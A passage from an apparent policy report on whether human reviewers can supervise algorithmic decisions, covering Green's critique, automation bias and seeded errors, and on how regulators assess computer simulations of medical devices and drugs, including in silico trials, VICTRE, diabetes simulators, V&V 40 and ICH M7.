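Even a supervisor who caught all 20 errors would leave more mistakes than the machine made, because of the 29 wrong overrides. Supervision would reduce mistakes if the wrong overrides fell to five, or if the supervisor checked only the selected files. At these rates of detection and wrong overrides, checking a group of files reduces mistakes only if the machine is wrong about more than 9 percent of them. It is wrong about 12 percent of the selected files but only 2 percent of all files.

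Choosing the files at random would not work as well. A hundred random files would contain only two errors on average, so the supervisor would catch 0.6 errors and create 2.9 new ones. The agency needs some sign that a file may contain an error, such as an unusual product or a disagreement between two models. If the model is most confident where it is most wrong, the supervisor will get the wrong files when the agency selects them by the model's confidence score.

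The total also counts all errors equally. If the machine's 20 errors are all unsafe products it would approve, and the 29 wrong overrides all refuse good products, the supervisor prevents 6 unsafe approvals but causes 29 wrongful refusals. That is worthwhile if an unsafe approval is more than about five times as bad as a wrongful refusal.

### Green's case against oversight requirements

Ben Green, Chen's co-author, used this kind of evidence to criticize policies that require human oversight. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveyed 41 policy documents from around the world, including 23 enacted or proposed laws. Some of the policies restrict decisions made solely by a machine, some say that officials must be free to override the algorithm, and some demand "meaningful" oversight.

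Green thinks people can't reliably do what any of these policies ask. An agency can escape a ban on solely automated decisions by adding an official who approves everything. Officials who are free to override a system often do so badly. American judges, for example, detained defendants despite recommendations for release based on risk scores. Policies that demand meaningful oversight require officials to understand the system and weigh its advice against other factors, but neither explanations nor training reliably gets them to do so. Agencies often buy a system because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to spot its mistakes. Green thinks spotting those mistakes is harder than making the predictions.

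Green argues that requiring human supervision also does harm, because it makes people comfortable with systems they should reject. His main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a risk score when sentencing as long as they kept their discretion. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green points out that a score is useless unless it changes some sentences, which the court said it must not do.

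He would require an agency to publish a written justification, and get public approval for it, before adopting an algorithm for a high-stakes decision. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency would ask how much discretion the decision needs and whether tests show that the algorithm is trustworthy. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the algorithm could decide mostly or entirely alone. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people would decide, with help from the algorithm only if rigorous research showed that it improved their decisions. Wherever an agency planned to rely on a human supervisor, it would need experiments showing that people can do that job.

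Green is the best-known critic of oversight rules, but he does not oppose all unsupervised review. Applied to drug review, his scheme might well let a tested program check whether an application is complete without anyone looking at each result. It would keep people in charge of weighing benefits against risks.

The Allegheny findings are the most direct evidence against the claim that people can't supervise algorithms. Green mentions them as an exception, but the Allegheny work may resemble drug review more than the online experiments do, because the staff were trained and could consult the original records. The evidence about judges is also disputable. A judge who detains more people than the score recommends may be biased or overcautious, or may be weighing something the score leaves out, and comparing the judge's decisions with the score can't show which.

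Another reply is that a person who rarely catches errors may still be useful in other roles that Crootof, Kaminski and Price list, such as giving reasons or answering for the outcome. Green would answer that the person usually gets the blame without having had much control. His objection seems right when a law justifies human supervision as a safeguard against mistakes, as most of the policies he surveyed do.

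Meeting Green's demand for evidence would also be expensive. Langer and colleagues note that an agency might have to repeat its experiments whenever the software or the staff changed, and companies now replace language models every few months. They suggest starting with a checklist and running an experiment if the result is unclear.

### Designs that might help

Making people judge before they see the output has the best experimental support, although the benefit in Green and Chen's study was very small. Compared with showing the prediction from the start, it raised scores by 0.03 standard deviations when people judged defendants and 0.05 when they judged borrowers. Part of the gain came from training, because people who saw the model's answer after giving their own got better at later cases. Judging first can also lead people to make too little use of a machine's advice, as Dzindolet and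 colleagues and Moes and colleagues found in laboratory experiments in 1999. In drug review the bigger problem is time, because a reviewer who forms an independent view of a 500,000-page application has already done most of the work the machine was supposed to save. It would be more practical to ask for an independent judgement on one question, such as whether the liver data are worrying.

In Skitka's experiment, training on automation bias reduced one kind of error and left the other unchanged. Alberdi (2009), who studied automated alerts in health care, argues that training and new procedures, though popular remedies, do not address all the causes of apparent over-reliance. A reviewer may accept a wrong summary out of deference, or because the fact it omits never appeared on the screen. Training people to be less deferential won't help much in the second case.

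In Green and Chen's study, giving participants immediate feedback on outcomes removed most or all of the benefit of the model. Each outcome was a yes or no, and many participants responded by moving their estimates towards 0 or 100 percent. A regulator could make the same mistake by drawing too much from one drug that turned out badly.

Seeded errors are mistakes that an agency plants on purpose to see whether reviewners notice them. Airports similarly project pictures of weapons onto X-rays of real luggage. The method has a great advantage over asking reviewers how carefully they read, because it measures their performance directly. The measurement is rough unless the agency plants many errors. A reviewer who catches 30 percent of errors on average will usually catch between 2 and 10 out of 20, so an agency that planted only 20 could not distinguish a fairly good reviewer from a poor one.

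These experiments only indirectly support planting errors to make reviewers more vigilant. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite research in which people who repeatedly saw an algorithm make the same mistake relied on it less. That could help, but it could also lead to more mistaken overrides, which caused most of the harm in the invented example. An agency should therefore also plant difficult but correct outputs and count how many the reviewers reject.

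Auditing a sample of files afterwards can show whether supervision helps, although it does not stop errors from taking effect. In the example, a random tenth of the files would contain two machine errors on average, and about 12 percent of such samples would contain none, so an agency would need to combine results from several batches. Auditing the overrides takes much less work because the supervisor changed only 35 outputs. A second team could study all of them and discover that 29 of the changes were wrong, but those files would not reveal the 14 errors that the supervisor had missed.

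Allegheny required a manager's approval before staff could ignore the software's most serious warnings, and a similar rule might block bad overrides in drug review. It would also make good overrides harder. Green lists such approval among the practices that still need proper evaluation. If the manager sees only the model's summary and the reviewer's objection, the manager will probably side with the model too often.

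More time for each file should help, since De-Arteaga and colleagues cite studies suggesting that time pressure and complex tasks increase reliance on automation. If the supervisor in the example has 500 hours, reading all 1,000 files allows half an hour for each, while reading 100 selected files allows five hours. The doubled detection rate in the table's last row assumes that the extra time helps, which an agency would have to test, since nobody in these experiments spent close to five hours on a case.

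### From students to drug reviewers

Automation bias affects experts too. In 2023, Dratsch and colleagues found that wrong suggestions from software made radiologists of all experience levels read mammograms less accurately, though the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. Skitka also reports that the bias persisted when professional pilots worked in pairs. It is therefore unwise to assume that a doctorate or years at the FDA would protect a reviewer, but nobody can predict from the 3.92 wrong instructions out of six how many wrong summaries a toxicologist would accept.

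How well people supervise an algorithm probably depends more on the kind of task than on their job title. De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that research on automation bias has mostly used tasks with an answer that a person could find by looking, such as whether a gauge is in the red. Research on the opposite tendency, ignoring a good algorithm, has mostly used forecasts, such as of exam results or rearrests. Drug review involves both kinds of task. A reviewer may trust the machine too much when checking whether a summary reports the right number of deaths, and too little when predicting how a drug will behave in a million patients. An agency that used the same safeguard for both tasks could easily make one of these problems worse.

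Language models add a difficulty because, unlike flight alarms and risk scores, they give fluent reasons for their verdicts. Green cites experiments in which explanations made people trust recommendations more, even when the recommendations were wrong. A missing fact is also harder to notice in a smooth summary than on a gauge. However, a model can link each statement to a page in the application, which would let reviewers check the source much as the hotline staff did. They might not follow the links, though. Students in the simulator could check every instruction against the gauges or the map, and they still followed about two-thirds of the wrong ones.

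The hotline staff had also learned their job before the software was introduced, as most FDA reviewers have. Results from today's staff may therefore overstate how well successors who start out with AI summaries could supervise the AI.

An agency could learn a lot by testing its own reviewers on old applications. Some reviewers would work without AI, some would get correct AI summaries, and some would get AI summaries with planted errors, all with a realistic amount of time. The agency could then compare the groups' errors with each other and with the model's. Old applications are an imperfect test because reviewers may recognise a famous drug and nobody knows how most of the refused products would have turned out. Planted factual errors avoid the second problem because the agency knows what it changed.

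## Computer simulation compared with physical testing of medical devices

Researchers have checked simulations of medical devices mainly by using them to reproduce human trials that other teams had already run. The average results often agree, but results can differ for particular patients or harms that a regulator would care about.

### How to build an in silico trial

An in silico trial tests a treatment on computer models of patients. Sarrami-Foroushani, Lassila and colleagues (2021), in *In-silico trial of intracranial flow diverters replicates and expands insights*, simulated a treatment for brain aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. Doctors thread a flow diverter, a tube of fine braided wire, into the artery so that it covers the mouth of the aneurysm. Less blood then enters the bulge, and ideally the blood inside clots and seals it off. The team built the trial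 in five steps:

1. **Patient model.** Modellers describe the anatomy and choose equations for how the body behaves. The team took the shapes of real arteries from three-dimensional scans and used the standard equations of fluid flow to work out how blood moves through them.
2. **Virtual cohort.** Modellers then assemble a set of virtual patients. The team started with 301 aneurysms from a European research project and kept 82 that met the entry criteria and had clear enough scans. They simulated each one with normal and with high blood pressure, which made 164 virtual patients.
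3. **Device model.** The simulated flow diverter had 48 wires, each 30 micrometres thick.
4. **Simulated use.** Software placed one device in each artery, following published advice on sizing. Some trials also simulate a clinician's decisions, such as how a radiologist reads an image.
5. **Link to a clinical outcome.** The equations give the speed of the blood, but patients need the aneurysm to close. The team counted a treatment as successful if the average speed inside the aneurysm fell by more than 35 percent, a threshold that came from a simulation study of 12 treated aneurysms.

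Most of these virtual patients were copies of real people, but virtual patients can also be synthetic. To make a synthetic patient, a modeller draws each trait, such as the width of an artery, from a statistical distribution. This makes very large cohorts possible.

The weakest part of a simulated device trial is often the link between the simulated physics and a clinical outcome. Aycock, Battisti and colleagues (2024), in *Toward trustworthy medical device in silico clinical trials*, think building this link may be one of the hardest challenges, because researchers usually have only a hypothesis about how a physical quantity such as pressure affects a patient's health. They also warn that one inaccurate part can ruin the whole simulation.

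### Flow diverters in 164 virtual patients

Sarrami-Foroushani and colleagues compared their results with three human trials of the same device.

| Trial | Aneurysms | Average width | Patients given several devices | Aneurysms closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation, normal blood pressure | 82 | 9.1 mm | None | 82.9% (predicted) |
| Simulation, high blood pressure | The same 82 | 9.1 mm | None | 67.1% (predicted) |
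| PUFS | 109 | 18.2 mm | 98% | 73.6% at 6 months, 86.8% at 1 year, 95.2% at 5 years |
| ASPIRe | 207 | 14.5 mm | 19% | 74.8% at 7.8 months |
| PREMIER | 141 | 5.0 mm | 6% | 76.8% at 1 year |

About half the patients in the human trials had high blood pressure. An equal mix of the two simulated groups gives a success rate of 75 percent, which is very close to most of the human results within the first year. Sarrami-Foroushani and colleagues concluded that they had replicated the trials.

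The agreement is weaker than it looks, because the simulation calculates how much the device slows the blood but not when the aneurysm will close. In PUFS the closure rate rose from 74 percent at six months to 95 percent at five years, so the prediction fits the first figure but is 20 points too low for the second. In their discussion, the team put the three trials' results at 74 to 77 percent after about a year, although their own table gives 86.8 percent for PUFS at that point.

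The match is also weaker among aneurysms of similar size. The simulation predicted that about 62 percent of aneurysms wider than 10 mm would close, compared with about 81 percent of narrower ones. But PUFS had a higher closure rate than PREMIER after a year, even though its aneurysms were much wider. This may be because nearly all PUFS patients received several devices. The team cites a study of 523 treatments that found no significant link between the number of devices and closure. They also checked that a single simulated device covered the aneurysm's mouth about as densely as in practice. If they are right that the number of devices matters little, the simulation probably got the effect of size wrong for these patients.

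The team's simulations predicted that high blood pressure makes the treatment fail more often. None of the three human trials reported on this, so they can't confirm the prediction. The team based the simulated flow for normal blood pressure on measurements from 17 healthy adults with an average age of 28, while the virtual patients were about 55 on average.

The simulation did not replace any test a regulator had asked for, since the FDA had first approved a flow diverter in 2011. It also relied on physical evidence, including the original scans, laboratory tests of the method for placing the device, and the three human trials. The people in the scans had never received a flow diverter, so nobody could compare a prediction with the person's actual outcome. The team planned a later study to make that comparison.

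### VICTRE and the human trial it copied

FDA scientists ran a larger test. In *Evaluation of Digital Breast Tomosynthesis as Replacement of Full-Field Digital Mammography* (2018), Badano, Graff and colleagues simulated breast cancer imaging with both digital mammography, which produces a flat X-ray image, and tomosynthesis, which combines X-rays from many angles into a three-dimensional one. Their simulation, VICTRE, copied a human trial that a sponsor had submitted to the FDA to get tomosynthesis approved on a Siemens machine.

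In the human trial, which took about four years, 326 women had both kinds of scan and 31 radiologists read the images. For VICTRE, software generated 2,986 breasts with random arrangements of fat, glands, ducts and blood vessels, flattened them as a real machine would, and simulated X-rays passing through them. The team had inserted solid masses about 5 mm across and clusters of calcifications (tiny specks of calcium) into some of the breasts. Thirty computational readers then looked for the lesions.

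Both trials measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the chance that a reader will find an image with a lesion more suspicious than one without. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect reading gives 1.

| Lesions | Simulated mammography | Simulated tomosynthesis | Difference | Human mammography | Human tomosynthesis | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.901 | 0.960 | +0.059 | 0.818 | 0.861 | +0.043 |
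| Masses | 0.830 | 0.921 | +0.090 | 0.858 | 0.923 | +0.065 |
| Calcifications | 0.971 | 0.998 | +0.027 | 0.796 | 0.749 | −0.047 |

Tomosynthesis did better overall in both trials, and chance could easily account for the gap between +0.059 and +0.043. Badano and colleagues concluded that the simulation would have led to a similar regulatory decision.

The two trials gave opposite results for calcifications. The human result is based on only 29 calcified lesions, so by itself it could be due to chance. But the gap between the two results is about 2.3 times its standard error, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about 2 percent of the time. Badano and colleagues call the trials consistent because tomosynthesis helped more with masses than with calcifications in both. But a regulator who wanted to know whether tomosynthesis finds calcifications better would have had clear evidence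 from the simulation that it does and weak evidence from the radiologists that it does not.

The team suggests some reasons for this. The human trial counted any lesion with some calcification, while the simulated clusters were all alike. Simulated women also don't move, which keeps tiny specks sharp in the image. The computational readers had an easier task because the software gave them the exact location to check, whereas radiologists have to search the whole image. On ordinary mammograms, calcifications were easier to detect than masses for the computational readers but harder for the radiologists, so the simulation may have left out much of what makes calcifications difficult to detect.

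The overall match also depends on the mix of lesions. About half the simulated lesions were masses, but the human trial had 85 masses and 29 calcified lesions. Reweighting the simulated results to that mix would raise the overall advantage of tomosynthesis from 0.059 to about 0.074. That is further from the 0.043 found in the human trial, though the difference could still be due to chance.

Badano and colleagues adjusted the lesions in advance to make simulated mammography score about as well as published trials had reported, so the mammography scores can't count as successful predictions. To make the test fairer, they did not look at the results for tomosynthesis while building the models, so the difference between the two methods is a better test.

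Researchers estimate that VICTRE took 1.75 years and needed a third of the human trial's resources. They say such simulations should complement human trials and make them smaller, not replace them. The FDA relied on the human trial for its decision on the Siemens machine. In 2024, another trial with more than 100,000 patients was still comparing the two technologies.

### A simulator in place of animals

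A diabetes simulator replaced a physical test. People with type 1 diabetes need insulin from outside the body, and an artificial pancreas supplies it automatically. A sensor measures glucose, an algorithm chooses the dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin causes hypoglycaemia, or dangerously low blood sugar.

Researchers at the University of Virginia and the University of Padova built a simulator with 100 virtual adults, 100 adolescents and 100 children. It also imitates the errors of particular glucose sensors and how particular pumps deliver insulin (Dalla Man and Cobelli, 2009, *In Silico Preclinical Trials*). Simulating a day of treatment takes less than two seconds, according to *Diabetes Technology*, a review of the field.

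The FDA accepted the simulator as a substitute for animal tests on 18 January 2008. Cobelli (2022), one of its developers, recalls that the Virginia team got permission in April 2008, based on simulation alone, to test an artificial pancreas in people. The University of Virginia said that this cut development time from several years to six months.

Human trials, which remained compulsory, showed that real patients had hypoglycaemia much more often than the simulator's virtual patients did. Visentin, Dalla Man and colleagues (2014) acknowledge this serious flaw in *The University of Virginia/Padova Type 1 Diabetes Simulator Matches the Glucose Traces*. The developers revised the simulator in 2013 using new findings about how insulin acts when glucose is already low and about glucagon, a hormone that raises glucose, as Dalla Man, Micheletto and colleagues (2014) explain in *The UVA/PADOVA Type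 1 Diabetes Simulator*. The revised version still gave the same meal the same effect at breakfast as at dinner, which is not true of real patients. The developers corrected this in a 2017 version, according to the review *Cross-fusion of digital twins and artificial intelligence in diabetes*.

Hypoglycaemia is the best-known danger of insulin, and the simulator had included it from the start. The mistake was tolerable because a human trial came next. If the FDA had accepted the simulator in place of human trials as well, the problem might have been discovered only after patients were using the product at home.

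Researchers still disagree about whether simulation makes animal tests of automated insulin delivery unnecessary. *Automated closed-loop control of diabetes*, a 2018 review, reports that nobody has used animals to design the control algorithms since 2008. *Validation in diabetic rats of a fully automated insulin delivery system* (2025) argues that a device needs testing in a living body before it reaches people, because no simulation can include every disturbance it will meet in real use. The paper also acknowledges that results in animals don't always carry over to humans. It is unclear whether animal tests would have revealed that the 2008 simulator underestimated hypoglycaemia.

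### Verification, validation and uncertainty

Engineers ask two separate questions about a model. Verification asks whether the computer solves the equations correctly, and validation asks whether those equations describe reality well enough. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, explain how the two fit together by splitting the error of a prediction into three parts:

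observed result − predicted result = α + ε + ν

Here α is error from imperfect input data, such as a blurred scan. The term ε is error in the model itself, such as treating an artery as rigid when it stretches, and ν is numerical error, which arises because computers solve most such equations only approximately.

Verification checks for mistakes in the code and for numerical error. Software typically divides an artery or an implant into small cells and calculates an approximate answer for each. With many methods, halving the cell size should cut the error to a quarter, for example from 8 percent to 2 percent. Engineers run the code on a problem with a known answer, and if the error shrinks more slowly than it should, the code probably contains a mistake. They then use smaller and smaller cells on the real problem until the answer stops changing much.

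Once ν is negligible, engineers can validate the model by comparing its predictions with physical measurements. If errors in the input data average out over many experiments, the average difference is roughly ε, the error in the model itself.

Verifying a model before comparing it with a bench test matters because errors can cancel. Suppose a model's equations make it underestimate the stress in a wire by 10 percent, and cells that are too large make it overestimate the stress by about the same amount. The prediction will match the bench test almost perfectly. An engineer who skipped verification would trust the model, but its predictions would get worse if someone used smaller cells.

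Engineers also need to know how uncertain a prediction is. If a model predicts that an implant will warm the surrounding tissue by 2°C and the safe limit is 4°C, an uncertainty of 1°C doesn't affect the decision, but an uncertainty of 3°C does, because the actual warming could exceed the limit. *Credibility assessment of in silico clinical trials for medical devices* (Pathmanathan, Aycock and colleagues, 2024), written mostly by FDA staff, therefore suggests testing whether a study's conclusion still holds given the uncertainty. It also points out that human trials don't usually include every measurement error in the uncertainty of the final result, so a careful simulation may look less certain than a human trial simply because it includes more of the sources of error.

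### How much evidence is enough

A computer model can be credible only for particular purposes, however much it is tested. Under V&V 40, a standard the American Society of Mechanical Engineers published in 2018, the evidence a model needs depends on the risk of relying on it. That risk combines model influence, which is how much a decision depends on the model compared with other evidence, and decision consequence, which is how much harm a wrong decision could do.

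Viceconti and colleagues cite a 2019 paper in which Morrison and colleagues applied the standard to centrifugal blood pumps, whose spinning parts can tear red blood cells (haemolysis). A hypothetical pump that a company wants to sell for two purposes illustrates the logic.

| | Heart surgery lasting a few hours | Supporting a failing heart for weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Question of interest | Does the pump damage too much blood? | Does the pump damage too much blood? |
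| Context of use | The model finds the speed likely to do most damage, and the company then tests the pump with real blood at that speed | The model alone shows that damage is acceptable at speeds nobody has tested |
| Model influence | Low | High |
| Decision consequence | Moderate | High |
| Verification | Cell-size check on one typical case | Cell-size checks across the whole range of speeds |
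| Validation | Pressure and flow measured in one real pump | Flow and blood damage measured in several pumps, at speeds close to those in question |
| Uncertainty | Effect of the most important inputs | Effect of all uncertain inputs on the final conclusion |

A model that is good enough to choose the speed for a bench test of blood damage could easily fail as a substitute for the test, even though the equations and software are the same. If the model chose the wrong speed for the bench test, the company would still have one real measurement of blood damage. If the model replaced the test, there would be no measurement at the relevant speeds to correct it.

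Measuring the flow would also not be enough in the second case, because the model has to predict blood damage from the flow and could get the flow right but the damage wrong. Viceconti and colleagues call this issue applicability, meaning how closely the validation tests resemble the model's intended use.

A model that passes every test can still give wrong results if its inputs are wrong. Viceconti and colleagues give the example of a hip implant tested on artificial bone. The model may predict the strain on that bone well, but its conclusions about patients will be wrong if the user misjudges how dense their bones are or how many steps they take in a year.

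As of 2024, the FDA's guidance on device models was *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions*, which builds on V&V 40. According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, a sponsor states the question and the context of use, assesses the risk, plans the evidence and decides how rigorous each part must be. The sponsor checks that the plan is adequate before running the studies and judges the results afterwards. The guidance accepts eight categories of evidence, including comparisons with bench tests, with individual animals or patients, and with whole populations.

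Software could probably check some of this work, such as whether a sponsor repeated a calculation with smaller cells. But the standard leaves open how bad an outcome has to be to count as a high consequence and how much evidence is then enough, and both are value judgements.

V&V 40 and the FDA guidance cover models based on physics or physiology, but not machine-learning models. Viceconti and colleagues argue that a model that only learns patterns from data can never be truly validated, because its record of past successes is the only reason to trust it. Many in silico trials will combine the two kinds, for instance by using physics to calculate the pressure in an artery and machine learning to predict whether the patient will have a stroke. Pathmanathan and colleagues say nobody yet has a unified way to assess such a combination.

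### Special problems of virtual cohorts

Checking a virtual cohort is harder than checking a model of a single pump or patient. A mesh cell size that works for one patient's artery may be too large for another's, so engineers may have to repeat the check on many virtual patients. They also need to show that the cohort varies in the same way real patients do.

According to Pathmanathan and colleagues, cohorts of virtual patients commonly have the right average but vary too little. Such a cohort might still help a sponsor design a human trial but might not be good enough to replace one. Cohorts can also vary too much, especially if the modeller draws each trait separately. For example, women's hearts are smaller than men's on average and also differ electrically, so drawing heart size and electrical behaviour independently will create some implausible patients. This may be acceptable in a safety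 test, where extreme cases are useful, but it would distort an estimate of how many patients benefit.

The best check is to compare each virtual patient with the person it represents. In one study that Pathmanathan and colleagues describe, researchers built models of seven patients' hearts from their responses to one pattern of electrical pacing, then tested whether the models could predict the responses to a second pattern. Synthetic patients have no real counterparts, so researchers can only compare groups, as in VICTRE.

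Pathmanathan and colleagues warn that agreement between groups may be "the right answer for the wrong reason". They therefore recommend, as do Aycock and colleagues, checking the simulation from the bottom up. A sponsor would first check the device model against bench tests, then the patient model against real patients, then the two models together, and finally the whole cohort. In VICTRE, this might have meant comparing computational readers with radiologists on calcifications alone before looking at the overall result.

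Modellers also have freedoms that people running human trials don't. They can give every virtual patient both treatments, which makes comparisons much more precise. They can also delete virtual patients who behave impossibly, which is sometimes necessary but could remove inconvenient results. VICTRE dropped only 14 of its 3,000 virtual patients, all because of computing errors. A regulator could ask sponsors to set the rules for deletion before they see any results.

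### From past agreement to future replacement

Even if a simulation has matched one human trial, a regulator still has to decide whether to accept the next simulation without a trial. This decision is difficult partly because validating a simulation always requires physical data. If sponsors stopped running physical tests, they would eventually have no recent data to compare their models with.

Developers reply that the same physical data can support many simulations. The best example is the heating of metal implants in MRI scanners, which can burn tissue. Because testing for burns on people would be unethical, engineers place a model of the implant in one of 15 virtual bodies, built from scans of 12 people and containing more than 300 kinds of tissue. They have used these bodies for many implants, so for a new implant they can concentrate on checking the device model against measurements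 in a tank of salty gel. This works partly because the physics is well understood and the outcome, a rise in temperature, is itself a physical quantity. Pathmanathan and colleagues caution that a model built to predict one outcome may not be suitable for another.

A second difficulty is that new devices may fall outside the range in which anyone has tested the model. Viceconti and colleagues say that V&V 40 assumes a model's error stays small over a wide range and then grows gradually. This is fairly true of most physics-based models. For example, a model that treats metal as perfectly elastic works well until the metal starts to bend permanently, then becomes steadily less accurate. For partly statistical models, Viceconti and colleagues advise never trusting a prediction outside the tested range.

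Sponsors could therefore have reasonable confidence in a simulation of a flow diverter with slightly thinner wires. If the wires also released a drug to promote clotting, past agreement would be little evidence of the simulation's accuracy, because the old equations don't account for the drug. Badano and colleagues similarly note that VICTRE's results don't apply directly to other makes of scanner.

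The third difficulty is rare harms, where simulation has both its greatest advantage and its worst weakness. A human trial with 300 patients has about a 74 percent chance of missing a harm that affects one patient in 1,000. A simulation can include far more patients. The device company Medtronic ran 50 million simulations to estimate how often the tiny hooks that hold a pacemaker in the heart would break. These covered wear that would take years to observe in people. Simulations can also include deliberate failures. *Closed-loop insulin delivery for treatment of type 1 diabetes* describes tests of what an artificial pancreas does when the sensor drops out or the patient misjudges a meal.

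A simulation can reveal a harm only if its equations allow that harm to happen. Medtronic's 50 million runs could show how often a hook breaks from wear, but they could not reveal an allergy to the metal because the virtual patients had no immune systems. Marks's worry about causes unknown to a simulation's builders is strongest here. Even a small human trial might reveal a common reaction that nobody had thought to model. Pathmanathan and colleagues accept that an in silico trial that reduces the number of human patients must still supply the same information about adverse events.

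Most of the published successes are also retrospective. One team simulated 11,400 hearts to compare two implanted defibrillators and matched the result of a human trial that had contradicted its organisers' expectations. This is more persuasive than matching a result that everybody expected, but the human trial had already finished. Teams whose simulations fail to match a known trial may be less likely to publish. Regulators would learn more if sponsors had to submit a simulation's predictions before starting the human trial.

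Another approach is to combine the simulation with a human trial. Pathmanathan and colleagues describe a statistical method for this, which its inventors applied to broken wires in implanted heart devices. The method counts the simulation as a certain number of extra patients, and reduces that number if the simulation's results differ from the trial's. Suppose 8 of 200 real patients have a broken wire, a rate of 4 percent, and the simulation predicts 5 percent. If this is close enough for the simulation to count as 100 patients, it adds 5 breaks, and the combined estimate is 13 in 300, or 4.3 percent. If the simulation had predicted 1 percent, it might count as no patients, and the estimate would stay at 4 percent. The method deliberately reduces the number more when the simulation predicts too few breaks than when it predicts too many. A sponsor could use the method to recruit fewer patients,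 but would still have to recruit some.

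## Computer models compared with animal and human testing of drugs

Nobody has equations for everything a drug does in the body, whereas engineers have good equations for how metal bends and how blood flows. Computer models of drugs therefore tend to be used for narrow questions, such as whether a chemical damages DNA or how much of a medicine remains in the blood after eight hours. Regulators accept some of these results in place of a laboratory test or a small human study. They have been much slower to accept computer predictions that a new drug will make patients better.

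### Predicting mutations from a chemical's structure

Manufacturing a drug leaves traces of other chemicals in it, and some of these impurities might cause cancer by damaging DNA. Laboratories usually check for this risk with the Ames test. Technicians take bacteria that have lost the ability to make a nutrient they need, expose them to the chemical, and put them on a plate with almost none of that nutrient. Only bacteria that regain the ability through a mutation can form colonies, so a plate with many more colonies than usual suggests that the chemical causes mutations.

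Under the guideline ICH M7, a company can predict the result of an Ames test on an impurity instead of running the test. (ICH is the International Council for Harmonisation, through which the FDA, other regulators and industry agree on common standards.) The company runs the impurity's structure through two programs. One applies rules that chemists have written about molecular fragments known to react with DNA, and the other is a statistical model trained on past Ames tests. If neither predicts that the impurity is mutagenic, the company can normally treat it as non-mutagenic without testing it. If either does, the company can have an expert review the result, run the Ames test, or keep the impurity below a strict limit.

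An invented example shows why the guideline calls for two programs. Suppose 100 of 1,000 impurities cause mutations, and each program misses 20 of them and wrongly flags 90 of the 900 harmless ones. If the programs' errors are independent, both miss only 4 of the dangerous impurities, and together they flag about 171 harmless ones. A false alarm usually leads to nothing worse than a laboratory test, but a miss may never be discovered, since cancer takes years to develop and a patient would have no reason to suspect an impurity. However, the programs, like two AI reviewers, may miss the same things, and as many as 20 dangerous impurities could then go undetected.

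The task suits computers because chemists understand much of the chemistry and have many past results to check predictions against. Predictions are less reliable for a molecule unlike any in those records. The programs also predict what would happen to the bacteria in the Ames test, so even a correct prediction can be wrong about people, as the test itself sometimes is. ICH M7 covers only impurities. A drug's active ingredient, which patients take in far larger amounts, still needs laboratory tests for genetic damage.

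### Heart cells and dangerous rhythms

Some drugs can cause torsades de pointes, a potentially fatal abnormal heart rhythm. Most of them block hERG, a channel that lets potassium out of heart cells to help them recover after each beat. Companies therefore test whether a new drug blocks hERG and whether it lengthens the QT interval, the part of a heart tracing that includes this recovery. These tests sometimes give false alarms. For example, the heart drug verapamil blocks hERG but rarely causes torsades, because it also blocks a calcium channel, which partly cancels the effect.

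The Comprehensive in vitro Proarrhythmia Assay (CiPA), an international programme in which the FDA takes part, tries to weigh such effects against each other. Technicians first measure how strongly the drug blocks several channels in cells. A computer model of a human heart cell then calculates how the voltage across the cell's membrane changes during a beat:

rate of change of voltage = −(sum of the currents through all channels) / capacitance

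In the simplest version, a drug at concentration C leaves a fraction 1/(1 + C/K) of a channel's current, where K is the concentration that blocks half the current. If C is a tenth of K, the channel loses about 9 percent of its current. Modellers put the reduced currents into the equation, turn the result into a score, and compare it with the scores of drugs whose risk doctors know.

The CiPA researchers tested the model by predicting the risk of known drugs that they had not used to build it. The test was fair but small, because relatively few drugs have a well-understood rhythm risk. If a model classified 14 out of 16 such drugs correctly, for example, its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 62 to 98 percent.

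The model needs laboratory measurements as input, so it can replace only part of the physical testing. It also can't predict harm by another route, such as damage to the heart muscle. Regulators treat its predictions as supporting evidence, and doctors still record heart tracings in human trials. A reassuring prediction may help a company argue that it doesn't need a separate human study of the QT interval.

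### Doses and drug interactions

Physiologically based pharmacokinetic models represent the body as compartments, such as the gut, liver, kidneys and fat, joined by the bloodstream. For each compartment, the software calculates how much drug enters, how much leaves and how much the organ breaks down. A modeller can change the size of the organs or the level of an enzyme to estimate what a dose would do in a child or in someone with liver disease.

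These models are especially useful for predicting interactions between drugs. A patient's total exposure to a drug equals the amount absorbed divided by the clearance, a measure of how fast the body removes the drug. Suppose one enzyme accounts for a fraction f of the clearance and a second medicine disables that enzyme completely. Exposure then rises by a factor of 1/(1 − f), which is 5 when f is 0.8 and 10 when f is 0.9. A fairly small error in f can therefore double the predicted exposure.

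A company can reduce this uncertainty with one human study, in which volunteers take the drug together with a strong blocker of the enzyme. If the model reproduces the result, regulators often accept its predictions for weaker blockers without further studies. This is reasonable because the effect of a weak blocker should fall between two that the company has measured, with no blocker and with a strong one. Predictions tend to be less reliable when the interaction involves the proteins that carry drugs in and out of cells, because scientists understand these proteins less well than the main enzymes.

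The model predicts a drug's concentration in the blood, not its benefit. It may show that a smaller dose gives a child the same blood level as an adult taking the adult dose, but the regulator still needs a reason to think that this level works equally well in children.

### What a binding model could show about kratom

The FDA drew a broad conclusion about kratom from a narrow prediction of which receptors its compounds bind to. Receptors are proteins that pass signals to cells, and most drugs act by binding to them. The agency's method, PHASE, makes its predictions by comparing a substance's structure with those of known drugs. In *Evaluating Kratom Alkaloids Using PHASE* (2020), Ellis, Racz and colleagues applied PHASE to compounds found in kratom and checked some of the predictions in laboratory binding tests.

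The case for banning a substance requires more than evidence that it binds to a receptor. Morphine and naloxone both bind to the main opioid receptor, but morphine activates it while naloxone blocks it, which is why doctors use naloxone to treat opioid overdoses. A compound that activates the receptor must also reach the brain in a sufficient amount at the doses people take. The government must then consider what users would do if it banned the product. The health department's 2018 warning that a ban could harm users was about their response, which a binding model does not predict.

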